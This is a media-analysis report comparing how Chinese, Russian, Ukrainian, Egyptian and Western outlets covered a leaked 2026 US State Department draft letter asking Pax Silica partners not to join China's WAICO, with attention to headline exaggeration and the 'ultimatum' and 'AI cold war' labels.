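"Digital sovereignty" (数字主权) broadly means a country's right to control its own data, networks and digital technology. Washington and its partners already disagreed about it. GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026) reports that in May Jacob Helberg warned Southeast Asian countries against trying to build complete AI systems of their own in the name of digital sovereignty. He thought this would waste scarce resources, and suggested they treat American and allied platforms as common infrastructure and build their own applications on top.

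The phrase may also appeal to governments that want to depend less on American companies. Saif Khan, the former Commerce Department adviser, told Axios that there were "many more calls now for AI sovereignty". A country can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and keep its data within its borders. But it would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version, so digital sovereignty is not simply a reason to choose China.

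Lin's answer was far more restrained than the newspaper commentaries. He did not call the plan coercive or hegemonic, predict that it would fail, threaten a response, or mention WAICO or Pax Silica. He was probably cautious partly because he was responding to a leaked draft. His general language also avoided offending Pax Silica members, some of which China might hope to bring into WAICO later. The newspapers could be blunter because nobody would read their words as a formal position of the Chinese state.

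### Did Washington go back on its word?

The most specific Chinese case against the letter was Hu Dingkun's (胡定坤, 2026) *正听丨强迫他国在AI领域“选边站队”不得人心* (roughly, "forcing other countries to pick sides in AI wins no hearts"). It appeared the next day in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry.

Hu Dingkun describes the draft fairly accurately. Hu says the State Department is still drafting the letter and distinguishes Pax Silica members from the other addressees. Hu also reports that the State Department calls all 35 addressees "Pax Silica economies". If that is correct, it supports Zhou Mi's reading of the AI Opportunity Statement as an extension of the coalition.

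Hu Dingkun argues that supply-chain security is a pretext for containing China. The column cites Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who wrote that Pax Silica was meant to create an economic bloc to compete with China across the whole range of AI technology. This supports the claim that China is the target, but Ray describes competition, not containment. Hu also quotes the US official's remark about trusted partners.

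According to the column, the letter implies that countries working closely with China on AI may lose access to American chips and closed models. Hu Dingkun finds it ironic that Washington complains of threats to its supply chains and then uses supply chains to threaten others. The irony seems stronger because the column doesn't mention China's use of minerals in the tariff war, which is one of the threats Washington has in mind.

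The quoted parts of the draft do not mention cutting off chips. In mid-November the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. The requirement covered Singapore even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica. Washington had put Singapore and three of its neighbours on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would be diverted to China. On 1 December Helberg assured partners that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. Washington was thus willing to use chips as leverage, as Hu Dingkun suspected, but its stated criterion was the risk of diversion, not whether a country had joined WAICO.

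The column also argues that many countries, especially developing ones, are better off combining American technology with cheaper Chinese open models. One example is Kazakhstan, which had joined both groups. Hu Dingkun was the only one of these Chinese sources to mention it. Another is Chile, a Pax Silica member. The column says the Chilean think tank AthenaLab reported in July that membership had in theory given the country "priority access" to advanced American AI, but that Chile still depended on other countries' technology. AthenaLab thought Chile should consider workable alternatives outside the coalition, including Chinese open models.

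If Hu Dingkun summarises the AthenaLab report correctly, Chile is a better example than any in the other commentaries, because the argument comes from analysts in a country the letter would affect. But looking for alternatives is different from joining WAICO. The example shows why a member might resist a ban on Chinese technology, but the quoted parts of the draft did not propose one.

The column's most serious charge is that Washington is "going back on its word" (出尔反尔). Hu Dingkun writes that in May Helberg told the Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, that Pax Silica was not exclusive and that its signatories did not have to choose between China and the United States. According to Hu, Helberg said this to reassure Southeast Asian countries and attract them to the coalition.

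The column paraphrases the interview without giving its title or exact date, so Hu Dingkun is the only source for the wording of this assurance. The setting is correct, since Helberg was in Singapore on 21 May, promoting cooperation with the United States at a technology summit. But GovInsider's account of that appearance does not mention choosing sides.

Helberg's remarks at another event, a 29 January discussion of the coalition at a Washington think tank, offer stronger support. The event is listed in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Wong and colleagues report that he said he wasn't interested in a "purity test", and that anyone who held every country to such a standard "would quickly run out of friends". They also write that Washington originally said it wouldn't stop Pax Silica members from working with China. On 23 July, three weeks before the leak, Singapore's foreign minister,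 Vivian Balakrishnan, said that neither the US nor China was forcing Southeast Asian countries to choose, according to AsiaOne's *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides* (2026).

Helberg therefore probably said something close to what the column reports, and the draft would be hard to reconcile with that. WAICO had no members in May, so Helberg could say in Washington's defence that he had been talking about trade and ordinary cooperation with China, not membership of a rival organisation that did not yet exist. But an assurance that countries need not choose sides sounds much broader than that, and a government that relied on it would have grounds to feel misled. Washington had not sent the letter when the column appeared, however, so Hu Dingkun had evidence only that officials were considering a reversal.

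This is a better criticism than China Daily's appeal to the right to choose partners. A coalition may set conditions for membership, but telling countries there is no such condition and then adding one after they join is harder to defend.

### Shared arguments and missing facts

The five responses differ most in what they add to the basic complaint that Washington is turning technology into politics.

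| Date in August | Who responded | Main objection | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16th | Embassy in Washington | Washington is politicising trade and technology | AI progress slows |
| 16th | China Daily | Countries have a right to choose partners | The US isolates itself and innovates less |
| 17th | Global Times commentator | The plan goes against countries' interests | Countries evade it and a Chinese-led system grows |
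| 19th | Lin Jian | Choosing sides leads to bloc confrontation | No prediction |
| 20th | Hu Dingkun | Washington had promised the opposite | The US loses support |

Lin and the three newspaper writers all criticised zero-sum thinking and preferred open cooperation. None used the phrase "cold war", though the Global Times commentator came close with "a political iron curtain".

They also left out many of the same facts. None of the five mentioned that Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to Chinese models, which would narrow the choice they wanted other countries to have. None mentioned China's use of minerals as a weapon in the tariff war, or that the State Department had declined to comment on the draft. The Reuters report in the Taipei Times also said that AI systems could now hack autonomously, which had forced a "global reckoning" over their power. All five left this out, though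 it gives governments a security reason to care whose AI they depend on.

They also did not discuss China's own efforts to recruit members for WAICO. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, says in the university's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that both Washington and Beijing have long put pressure on Southeast Asia and are now "much more prepared to do so publicly". Beijing wanted its neighbours to join WAICO but had not told them to stay out of Pax Silica, so the Chinese complaint about the American draft was fair on that point.

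## How did Vedomosti, CNews and other Russian outlets present it?

Russian outlets reported the story within hours of the Reuters report. Three state-linked outlets summarised it on 15 August, and business and technology publications followed over the next four days. The state-linked outlets were mostly calmer than the others. The phrases "ultimatum" and "cold world war" appeared in publications for people who buy, sell and manage technology.

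### Three short reports on 15 August

RIA Novosti, a news agency belonging to the state media company Rossiya Segodnya, published *Вашингтон потребует от стран выбрать между США и КНР в сфере ИИ* (2026), or "Washington will demand that countries choose between the US and China on AI", at 1:04 in the morning. Apart from the verb in the headline, it stays close to Reuters. It includes all three sentences that Reuters quoted from the draft, slightly shortened, and notes that the draft doesn't name China. It also reports that the State Department declined to comment and that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the text would change. Like Reuters, RIA describes Pax Silica as an initiative to secure supply chains, whereas the English edition of Global Times had written of "Western dominance".

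RIA's largest omission is the Chinese organisation, WAICO. The article quotes the American objection to "duplicative initiatives" but never mentions WAICO, so readers learn that countries must choose between Washington and Beijing but not what they might join on the Chinese side. Above the article, RIA also put a three-point summary written by its own AI tool. The summary says there are "about 35" addressees, while the article says exactly 35, and it omits the possibility that officials might still change the text.

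Vesti, the news site of the state broadcaster VGTRK, published its version 46 minutes later. The headline of Aleshin (2026), *Белый дом собирается потребовать от стран выбрать между США и КНР в сфере ИИ*, attributes the demand to the White House, while the text correctly attributes it to the State Department. The headline suggests a decision at the highest level, which an unsent State Department draft does not show. Aleshin also writes that the letter "will be sent" to 35 countries, and leaves out the refusal to comment and the uncertainty over whether it would be sent.

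Vesti quoted nothing from the draft. Its only quotation is Martina's sentence about the United States hoping to "starve" China of resources, which Aleshin translated with the milder "deprive" (лишить). Aleshin kept the end of that sentence, about AI that could bring military or economic dominance. Huanqiu Shibao and China Daily had both dropped the military part, so on this point the Russian state broadcaster described the American concern more fully than the Chinese papers did.

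Aleshin ended the article with a remark that was not in Reuters, by Gao Zhikai, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank. Gao said that China, unlike Washington, wants AI to serve peaceful purposes and not war and conquest. Vesti had published the remark on 21 June, almost two months before the leak, so Gao was not commenting on the letter. But readers who have just learned that advanced AI might bring military dominance then read that China has no such ambition. The contrast with Washington is too simple. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and both countries' armed forces are interested in AI.

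The third report is Life.ru's *США хотят заставить 35 стран выбирать между собой и Китаем* (2026). Life is a popular news site that, according to a notice on its pages, receives financial support from Russia's digital ministry. The headline says the United States "wants to force" 35 countries to choose, but the article is milder than the draft. Reuters quoted the draft as ruling out membership of conflicting initiatives, while Life says only that joining Pax Silica "may be incompatible" with them. Life also kept the main caveats.

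Life added that US officials were worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, after reports that it could break into closed systems of the National Security Agency. It said the officials were discussing limits on the use of the most powerful models abroad, which is relevant to a country thinking of relying on American AI. Reuters had reported that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access, but Life left that out.

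### What the technology sites added

iXBT, a Russian site about computers and consumer electronics, covered the letter on 16 August. Darth Sahara (2026), in *США требуют от 35 стран выбрать между американским и китайским альянсами*, a pseudonymous report, says in the headline that the United States "is demanding" a choice. The text is much more careful. It says that the draft is undated and that nobody knows whether Washington will send it at all.

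iXBT names The Next Web as its source, so the story had already passed through two newsrooms. Stanciuc had written there that the 35 countries were "now receiving the letter". Darth Sahara didn't repeat the mistake, and the Russian summary ended up more accurate on this point than the English article behind it.

Darth Sahara also kept two facts that were awkward for Beijing: China's use of minerals in the trade conflict and the possible limits on its best models. The report adds that Nvidia and other large companies had come out in favour of open models, disagreeing with OpenAI and Anthropic. This split in American industry over the kind of model China was promoting makes the contest look less like one between two governments.

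The iXBT report is weaker on Europe. It notes that Reuters named no European members of Pax Silica and concludes that nobody can yet tell whether any European government will face the demand. But the United Kingdom had signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, so it at least was an obvious candidate.

SecurityLab is a cybersecurity news site run by Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2021. The headline of its 19 August report, *35 стран получат письмо из Госдепа с ультиматумом* (Antipov, 2026), says that 35 countries "will receive a letter from the State Department with an ultimatum". This presents both the sending and the threat as settled, but the word "ultimatum" does not appear again in the article, and the last paragraph says that the date of sending is unknown and that the draft may change.

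Below the headline, Antipov sums up the contest as "Beijing's open models against Washington's closed club". This compares a type of software with a type of membership. Washington's AI Opportunity Statement endorses work on both open and closed models, and Chinese companies could close their best models while WAICO continued to admit new countries. Antipov also doesn't mention the limits that Beijing was considering, which would have weakened the contrast.

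Otherwise the article is a fair and mostly complete summary. It gives Kazakhstan a full paragraph and mentions that Washington pointed to the country's large mineral reserves when Kazakhstan joined in June. Those reserves help explain why American officials would care about Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, it would punish a country whose minerals it wants.

The five reports differ considerably in what they kept:

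| Report | Sending or text uncertain | State Department declined to comment | WAICO | Kazakhstan | Possible Chinese limits on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aleshin, Vesti | No | No | No | No | No |
| Life.ru | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Darth Sahara, iXBT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antipov, SecurityLab | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The three outlets with state ties left out WAICO, while the two technology sites explained it. Length is probably the main reason, since the three outlets' reports are only a few paragraphs long. But it may not be the only one, because WAICO was one of the two options in the choice the letter was about, and Vesti still included Gao's remark.

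### Business FM and CNews

Business FM, a radio station for a business audience, covered the subject on the evening of 17 August under the headline *Трансформируется ли технологическая гонка между США и Китаем в полноценное противостояние?* ("Will the technological race between the US and China turn into a full-scale confrontation?") (Ubodoev, 2026). The station treated the confrontation as a possibility, while other outlets wrote two days later that it was already under way.

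Business FM presents Pax Silica and WAICO as rival coalitions for developing AI. It says that the United States "controls supply chains", while Beijing is intent on developing the countries of the Global South, as Xi Jinping had said. The comparison favours China because it sets alleged American actions against the Chinese president's stated aims. Pax Silica's stated aims also include development, such as the American aid for Panama. The claim that the United States controls supply chains is also too broad, given China's hold on some critical minerals.

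CNews is a trade site for the Russian IT industry, with sections on government IT, banking software and the replacement of imported products. Its 19 August report has the most playful headline of the group, *Человечество делят на два блока* (CNews, 2026). The full headline means roughly that humanity is being divided into two blocs according to whether people love Chinese or American AI. The Russian verb has no subject, so the headline does not identify who is doing the dividing, but the opening paragraph names Washington alone.

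In that paragraph, CNews says that Washington intends to tie cooperation on AI to countries' foreign policy choices, and that countries taking part in both American and Chinese initiatives may face pressure from the US authorities. It adds that, for the technology industry, this would mean further division of supply chains, standards and access to advanced technology. It attributes this last point to "experts" (предупреждают эксперты, "experts warn").

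The first claim is sound, although CNews states it more firmly than a draft justifies. The second is vaguer than Reuters' report, which had specified exclusion from the coalition. "Pressure" could mean anything from a stern conversation to a loss of chip supplies, and the difference would matter to an IT manager in one of the 35 countries.

The prediction about industry matters most to CNews readers. The word "further" (дальнейшее) implies that the division began before the letter, which is correct, since American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls both predate Pax Silica. It is harder to say how much the letter itself would add to the division, since a membership rule does not by itself change anyone's suppliers or standards.

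In the body of its article, CNews credits the American broadcaster CNBC with the story and says that the State Department "is preparing an ultimatum" (готовит ультиматум) for several dozen countries. "Is preparing" is more accurate than SecurityLab's headline, because the letter was still in preparation. "Ultimatum" is more doubtful, because an ultimatum normally has a penalty and a deadline, and Reuters had reported a penalty but no deadline.

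CNews' opening has three of Entman's four parts of a frame. It presents pressure on countries and division in the industry as the problem, names Washington as the cause, and conveys an unfavourable judgement with the word "ultimatum". It does not recommend a response, whereas in the Chinese coverage Li Yong and the People's Daily Online commentary both suggested that countries keep working with everyone. CNews presents the division more as something outside the control of its readers, who run IT departments and companies and will have to prepare for it.

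### Vedomosti and the "cold world war"

Vedomosti is one of Russia's best-known business dailies. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal helped to found it in 1999, and its foreign owners sold their shares in 2015. After another change of ownership in 2020, several senior editors resigned and accused the new editor-in-chief of censorship. Vedomosti is privately owned but cannot write freely about the Russian state, though American and Chinese technology is a safer subject.

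Vedomosti's article of 19 August has the most dramatic title in the Russian coverage, *Как начинается холодная мировая война в сфере искусственного интеллекта* ("How a cold world war in artificial intelligence begins") (Vedomosti, 2026). The title combines "cold war", a long rivalry without direct fighting between the main powers, with "world war", which implies that nobody can stay out of it. The word "how" also presupposes that the conflict is beginning.

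The summary underneath is more cautious, presenting the split only as a possibility: "The US and China may split the world into two technological camps" (США и Китай могут расколоть мир на два технологических лагеря). By making both countries the subject, Vedomosti holds them jointly responsible, while the Chinese newspapers blamed Washington alone. On this point Vedomosti is closer to the Caixin Global commentary of two weeks later.

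It is reasonable to hold both governments responsible for the wider rivalry, because each has founded its own group. It is less fair to describe the letter that way, because only Washington was preparing to stop countries from belonging to both groups.

The Russian economist Valentin Katasonov took the Cold War comparison much further on the same day. He was writing for the Strategic Culture Foundation, an online journal that, according to the US Treasury, Russia's foreign intelligence service directs. Katasonov (2026), in *ИИ разделил мир на два противоборствующих блока*, "AI has split the world into two opposing blocs", treats the split as complete. His argument goes as follows:

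1. The United States led the world in AI, but China has been closing the gap quickly over the past three or four years and promoting its AI services abroad.
2. To win the race, each country has begun to gather a community of allies.
3. The allies are supposed to strengthen their leader's AI industry and to use only their leader's technology.
4. This closely resembles the nuclear arms race, during which NATO formed around the United States in 1949 and the Warsaw Pact around the Soviet Union in 1955.

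The first two steps are broadly right. The third is weak because neither group requires its members to use only one side's technology, and the quoted parts of the draft would not change that.

The military comparison has a similar problem. NATO and the Warsaw Pact each required their members to defend one another, and no country could have belonged to both. Pax Silica is non-binding, and Kazakhstan belonged to both groups when Katasonov wrote. The comparison would work better as a warning, because the American draft would move the two groups some way towards the exclusiveness of Cold War alliances. Katasonov describes this change as complete, but American officials were still discussing it.

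Andrey Kortunov, a historian and Valdai Discussion Club expert, questioned the picture of two blocs in March 2025, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He described the conventional view as a fight between the United States and China in which the West follows Washington, much of the rest of the world follows Beijing and everyone else watches. Kortunov thought this "simplistic black-and-white picture might be misleading". He cited the previous month's AI summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration that China, India and France all supported.

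Kortunov wrote before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, so his essay leaves open whether they have changed the picture. But their membership lists give him some support. Kazakhstan joined both, and Pax Silica extends well beyond the traditional West. The Paris vote also shows that governments can line up differently on regulation, minerals and whose models to buy, while a word such as "camp" suggests that they will line up the same way on all three.

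### Forecasts and protests

The Russian news coverage contains more forecasting than protest, although the short reports of 15 August contain little of either. Vedomosti wrote that a split might come, CNews reported a warning that it would deepen, and Business FM asked whether a confrontation would follow. RIA, Life, iXBT and SecurityLab quoted no Russian official or expert condemning the letter. Antipov's article includes a complaint about pressure but attributes it to the Chinese embassy. The words "force" and "ultimatum" are unfriendly, but much milder than the charges of bullying and coercion in the Chinese papers.

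Chinese and Russian forecasts also differed. Li Yong called the American plan a futile gamble, and the People's Daily Online commentator called it dead on arrival. None of the Russian news reports predicted that it would fail. The two camps forecast in Vedomosti and the further division forecast in CNews would each give Washington at least part of what it wants, because countries would take sides. Chinese writers had a reason to tell other governments that the demand was hopeless, since each government that believed them would be more likely to ignore it. Russian journalists were writing for domestic readers whose government the letter did not address, so they had less reason to encourage anyone to resist.

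The Russian tone may also have been more resigned because recent history has made a split seem more normal there. Western governments have restricted technology exports to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, and CNews has a section on replacing imports. Its readers already work with separate suppliers and standards. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits the coverage better than the idea that Russian editors were less critical of Washington.

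### Spectator, target or partner?

RIA, Vesti, Life, iXBT and SecurityLab gave Russia no part in the story, although it had signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia among the founding members, and AsiaOne reported the same from outside China and Russia.

The fullest Russian account of the signing is *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) in Российская газета, the Russian government's official newspaper. It names all 29 signatories, although its headline gives the number as "more than 25". Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, signed for Russia. His ministry gives financial support to Life.ru, which reported on the day of the signing that Russia was a founder. Life.ru's article on the American letter a month later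 mentioned neither the organisation nor Russia's membership.

Russian readers learned from the August reports that the United States wanted countries to stay away from a Chinese initiative, but not that Russia had helped to found it. The omission may not have been deliberate. The reports were quick summaries of a foreign story about Washington's partners, and a journalist summarising Reuters at one in the morning may not look for a Russian angle.

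Russian officials presented membership of WAICO as an opportunity to sell. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, said taking part would help promote Russian technology abroad, according to Российская газета. He added that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models. The next day Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of President Putin's administration, said Russia was ready to offer others its experience and solutions through the organisation, according to RT's *Россия готова предлагать другим опыт в сфере ИИ* (2026). Neither man described Russia as a customer for Chinese AI. To sell abroad, however, Russian developers would have to compete with Chinese models that are much stronger and often free to download.

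Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov voiced the protest that was missing from the August news reports. He discussed the two groups in an interview with the broadcaster RBC, which Vesti summarised on 28 August. Lavrov said that countries had not begun to divide into blocs on their own, but that someone "began to divide them" (их начали делить) because Washington saw China as its main competitor. He said the United States wanted to gather as many countries as possible "under its umbrella" and write rules that would stop them from "running over" to China's side.

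Two weeks after the leak, this was a reasonable description of what the draft would do. Lavrov was less convincing when he said that Pax Silica meant selling technology and imposing it "for the long term". A government that builds its public services on American systems may find it hard to replace them, but no member has to buy them. Buyers of Chinese or Russian systems could face the same difficulty.

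Lavrov called the Chinese project "open to all" and described Pax Silica as rather closed, private cooperation. His description of the Chinese project is fair, since China had invited all parties to join WAICO. He also cited unnamed "professional assessments" that China was moving faster and more efficiently in AI. China may well have been improving faster, though American companies still had the strongest models.

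Yet Lavrov qualified his support for the Chinese group, saying that Russia would in principle prefer to discuss AI universally, without sorting countries into national or ideological "apartments". His complaint thus came with a proposed remedy, which the CNews opening lacked. A universal forum such as the United Nations would also suit Russia, which has a veto there as a permanent member of the Security Council, whereas in WAICO it belongs to an organisation that China proposed and hosts.

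Lavrov made similar remarks in September. On the 7th he said that no single country should be allowed to dominate high technology, according to RIA Novosti. Nine days later, at a youth festival in Yekaterinburg, he gave Pax Silica as an example of the closed technology alliances that Washington was building, the regional news site Nakanune.RU (2026) reported. The business magazine Profile covered his remarks under a milder headline, *Россия наблюдает за работой американской коалиции по ИИ Pax Silica* (Gertsen, 2026), "Russia is observing the work of the American AI coalition Pax Silica". It reported that Lavrov wanted to understand what effect the coalition would have on real life. Profile added that the United States was preparing an ultimatum against double membership, so a month after the leak it was still using that word and still treating the ultimatum as something Washington had not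 yet delivered.

In November, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the WAICO agreement, another formal step in Russia's membership, and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti reported on the 18th. Vesti also cited an earlier statement by foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova that AI would become an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

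"Partner" is therefore the best of the three descriptions, but Russia was a partner that wanted to keep its own industry. In September Vesti reported that Russia would decide which sectors were to use only domestic AI, which does not fit Katasonov's description of an ally that uses only its leader's technology. In November it reported a Professor Maslov's view that China wanted to spread its own AI standards. Washington was writing to its own partners, so Russia was not a direct target of the letter, but it was one of the countries those partners would have to stop working with.

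## Were "ultimatum" and "AI cold war" particular to Chinese and Russian coverage?

Neither label was particular to Chinese and Russian coverage. Ukrainian, Egyptian and Western publications wrote of an ultimatum before the Russian technology press did, and "AI cold war" goes back to a 2018 American magazine article. The Chinese pieces don't seem to have used either label.

### How a draft became a demand

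Reuters wrote in its headline that the United States was "to tell" partners they must pick sides. In headlines, "to tell" means "will tell". India's Deccan Chronicle kept the headline when it reprinted Martina's report, but other newsrooms changed the verb, the tense or both.

Two Ukrainian outlets also used "ultimatum" in their headlines. On the morning of 15 August, the news channel 24 Kanal published Kolesnikova (2026), *Либо Вашингтон, либо Пекин* ("Either Washington or Beijing"), under a headline saying that the United States was preparing a "harsh ultimatum" (жесткий ультиматум). The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua also described an ultimatum in preparation in the headline of *Either the US or China*. Ukraine's InternetUA, in *США вимагають від країн обрати сторону в гонці ШІ з Китаєм* (2026), and the Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli, in *США требуют от 35 стран выбирать между американскими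 и китайскими платформами ИИ* (2026), reported that the United States was already demanding a choice.

The Egyptian news site Al Manassa used "ultimatum" in the headline of El-Taher (2026), *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations*. Two Western headlines from 17 August used "pick a side". Fortune ran Lazarus (2026), *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*, as a newsletter item, and The Next Web published *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. China's Science and Technology Daily used similar wording in *Forcing Others to Pick Sides in AI Gains No Support* (2026), a three-paragraph English comment published on 25 August.

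| Outlet | Date in August | Headline wording | Stage implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martina, Reuters | 14th | "to tell partners they must pick sides" | Planned |
| Aleshin, Vesti (Russia) | 15th | "is going to demand" | Planned |
| Argumenty Nedeli (Russia) | 15th | "demands" | Under way |
| Antipov, SecurityLab (Russia) | 19th | "will receive a letter" with an ultimatum | Certain to happen |
| Qi and Yin, Global Times (China) | 16th | "take-sides push" | Under way |
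| Science and Technology Daily (China) | 25th | "forcing others to pick sides" | Under way |
| Kolesnikova, 24 Kanal (Ukraine) | 15th | "preparing" a "harsh ultimatum" | Planned |
| InternetUA (Ukraine) | 16th | "demands" | Under way |
| El-Taher, Al Manassa (Egypt) | 16th | "preparing AI ultimatum" | Planned |
| Lazarus, Fortune (US) | 17th | "tells allies to pick a side" | Under way |
| The Next Web | 17th | "about to make its allies pick a side" | Planned |

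"Demand" is a reasonable translation into Russian or Ukrainian, since telling people that they must do something is much the same as demanding it. But Aleshin's subheading goes slightly too far by attributing to Reuters the statement that the US "will demand" a choice, because Reuters used a milder verb.

The change of tense is an error, because Reuters had not established that Washington would send the letter. Argumenty Nedeli, InternetUA and Lazarus all ran present-tense headlines above text that said the United States was only "preparing" to act. The text corrects the headline, but many people see only the headline. On 24 Kanal's page, the visible headline says an ultimatum is being prepared, but the page title has the United States "forcing" countries to choose, and the description written for search engines has it "demanding" that they give up Chinese projects.

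Some outlets also described a broader choice than the one in the draft, which, as quoted, concerned membership of two groups. Argumenty Nedeli's headline described countries as choosing between American and Chinese AI "platforms", which would affect what their companies and ministries could use. *Pick a side* (2026), a short comment in the English-language business publication China Economic Review, said countries that signed up to cooperate with China would be excluded from "any American AI initiatives". Reuters had reported that joining one Chinese framework would exclude them from one coalition. Lazarus wrote that the move was "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, models and minerals, but "starve" was Martina's word, not a quotation from the draft.

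Some outlets adapted the story for local readers. The Armenian news agency ARKA ran the Reuters text under the headline *Armenia will have to pick sides in US-China AI race* (2026), although Reuters had not mentioned Armenia. TechCentral told its South African readers that their country was not among the signatories. But its headline described a "US plan to split the world's AI alliances", a purpose that the Reuters story did not give. A Global Times commentator used nearly the same word on the same day, so that accusation was not confined to China either.

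These exaggerations don't follow political lines. Ukraine has good reason to distrust Russian descriptions of American policy, yet two Ukrainian sites reported an ultimatum and a third reported a demand. InternetUA also mistranslated Martina's remark that Chinese models had made "rapid gains" against American systems, saying the Chinese models had overtaken the American ones. Haste and the wish for a strong headline explain such mistakes better than propaganda does.

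### The letter that had "already" gone out

The largest change came from a single Chinese character. Xinhua's short bulletin on the foreign ministry's response, timestamped 15:33 on 19 August on its own website, begins by reporting that the American side "plans to write" (拟致信) to the signatories. Twenty minutes later the portal Sina carried the bulletin with the same two reporters named and the same text, except that the American side "has already written" (已致信).

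Sina had taken the text from a Chinese women's news site, so either site may have introduced the mistake. Xinhua may also have published 已 first and corrected it after others had copied it. Timestamps don't settle the question, because an editor can change a page's text without changing its timestamp. Either way, some Chinese readers read that their foreign ministry was responding to a letter the United States had sent, when it was responding to press reports about a draft.

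The mistake makes the ministry's answer look like an ordinary diplomatic objection to a letter that 35 governments have received. The letter may never go out, so the ministry is trying to influence the decision on whether to send it, while the addressees can still tell Washington what they think.

Stanciuc had made the same mistake in English. The Next Web's article of 17 August was more careful and noted that the letter "may yet be softened" before Washington sent it.

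### Was it an ultimatum?

The draft letter meets only part of the diplomatic definition of an ultimatum, which is a final demand with a deadline and a penalty for refusing.

- **Demand:** yes, on the whole. Membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of conflicting initiatives. The phrase "choose deliberately" is softer and sounds more like advice.
- **Penalty:** probably. Martina's full text has a warning of exclusion from the coalition, but not in the sentences quoted from the draft.
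- **Deadline:** none reported. The draft did not even have a date of its own.

The letter also wasn't final, since officials were still discussing it and might change the wording. Nobody had sent it yet, so no government could accept or refuse its terms. "Ultimatum" was therefore premature in mid-August. 24 Kanal, dev.ua, Al Manassa and CNews used "preparing an ultimatum", which is easier to defend but still assumes that the finished letter would be as strict as "ultimatum" suggests.

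People also use "ultimatum" loosely for any demand to choose or lose something, as when an employee must give up a second job or leave. The word fits the draft well in that sense. But in a headline about two great powers, readers may take it in the stricter sense, which suggests a crisis that will peak on a certain day.

El-Taher handled the word best, because the article under the headline qualifies it. El-Taher wrote that the letter was unsent and not, in its current form, a binding decision, and that joining the Chinese body "could jeopardize" a country's place in American initiatives. El-Taher also explained that a mild penalty might still worry governments because countries whose technology depends on American suppliers may face Washington's export controls on advanced chips. El-Taher keeps this possible consequence of falling out with Washington separate from the terms of the letter.

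China Economic Review wrote that China was "not known to have made any such ultimatum" to its own potential partners. This is a fair point about the rules of the two groups, even if the letter was not an ultimatum in the strict sense. Chinese newspapers made a similar argument but condemned the sender with the terms "coercion" and "bullying". The Russian technology sites used "ultimatum" (最后通牒 in Chinese), which is more neutral because it describes the form of a message.

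### The origin of "AI cold war"

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by Yujia He and Richard Heeks in an international relations journal, gives the fullest account of the phrase "AI cold war". It traces the phrase to *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*, which Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer published in the American magazine Wired in October 2018. Thompson and Bremmer had noticed that talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was already pervasive in the American media by that summer.

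Thompson and Bremmer meant the phrase as a warning. According to He and Heeks, the pair wanted the two governments to drop the rhetoric and cooperate on AI rules and standards. Thompson and Bremmer also foresaw that other countries would have to choose sides, in a way "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War". An American magazine had thus published much the same comparison eight years before Valentin Katasonov's reference to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which looked like the most extreme statement in the Russian coverage.

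Others used the phrase to call for more effort from the United States. During Joe Biden's presidency, Herman wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, about a cold war over AI that the United States was not fighting. Herman thought the danger came from Beijing and that the fate of Western liberal societies was at stake. On 10 November 2025, a month before Pax Silica existed, the Wall Street Journal (2025) ran an article about the AI cold war "that will redefine everything".

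The Next Web then applied the phrase to the letter on 17 August 2026, two days before Vedomosti wrote of a "cold world war". Russian technology journalists read The Next Web, since iXBT had named the site as its source on 16 August. But the comparison had been common for years, so Vedomosti, which added the word "world", did not need to borrow it from The Next Web.

Bremmer, who helped to popularise "AI cold war", also commented on the letter. In *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), a short video from his media company GZERO, he called the American coalition, Pax Silica, "good" and "overdue" but doubted whether Washington should tie it to an ultimatum demanding a broad choice between the two powers. He said many governments already worried about depending too much on the United States and that President Trump's policies might not last.

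### What the phrase adds, and why scholars object to it

"AI race" and "AI competition" could describe a contest between companies. He and Heeks argue that "AI cold war" adds military ideas and images and makes AI a matter of national security, in which the other state is a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. The term also invites parallels with the American-Soviet conflict.

In a review of 62 academic publications that used the phrase, along with major policy documents, writers who accept it give three main reasons. AI has both civilian and military uses, so a rival's progress in one may help it in the other. AI is also software, which makes it harder to keep within borders than a missile. And the United States and China are both spending heavily on military AI. In its 2023 strategy, the Pentagon seeks "decisive superiority on the battlefield", while the Chinese army is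 moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

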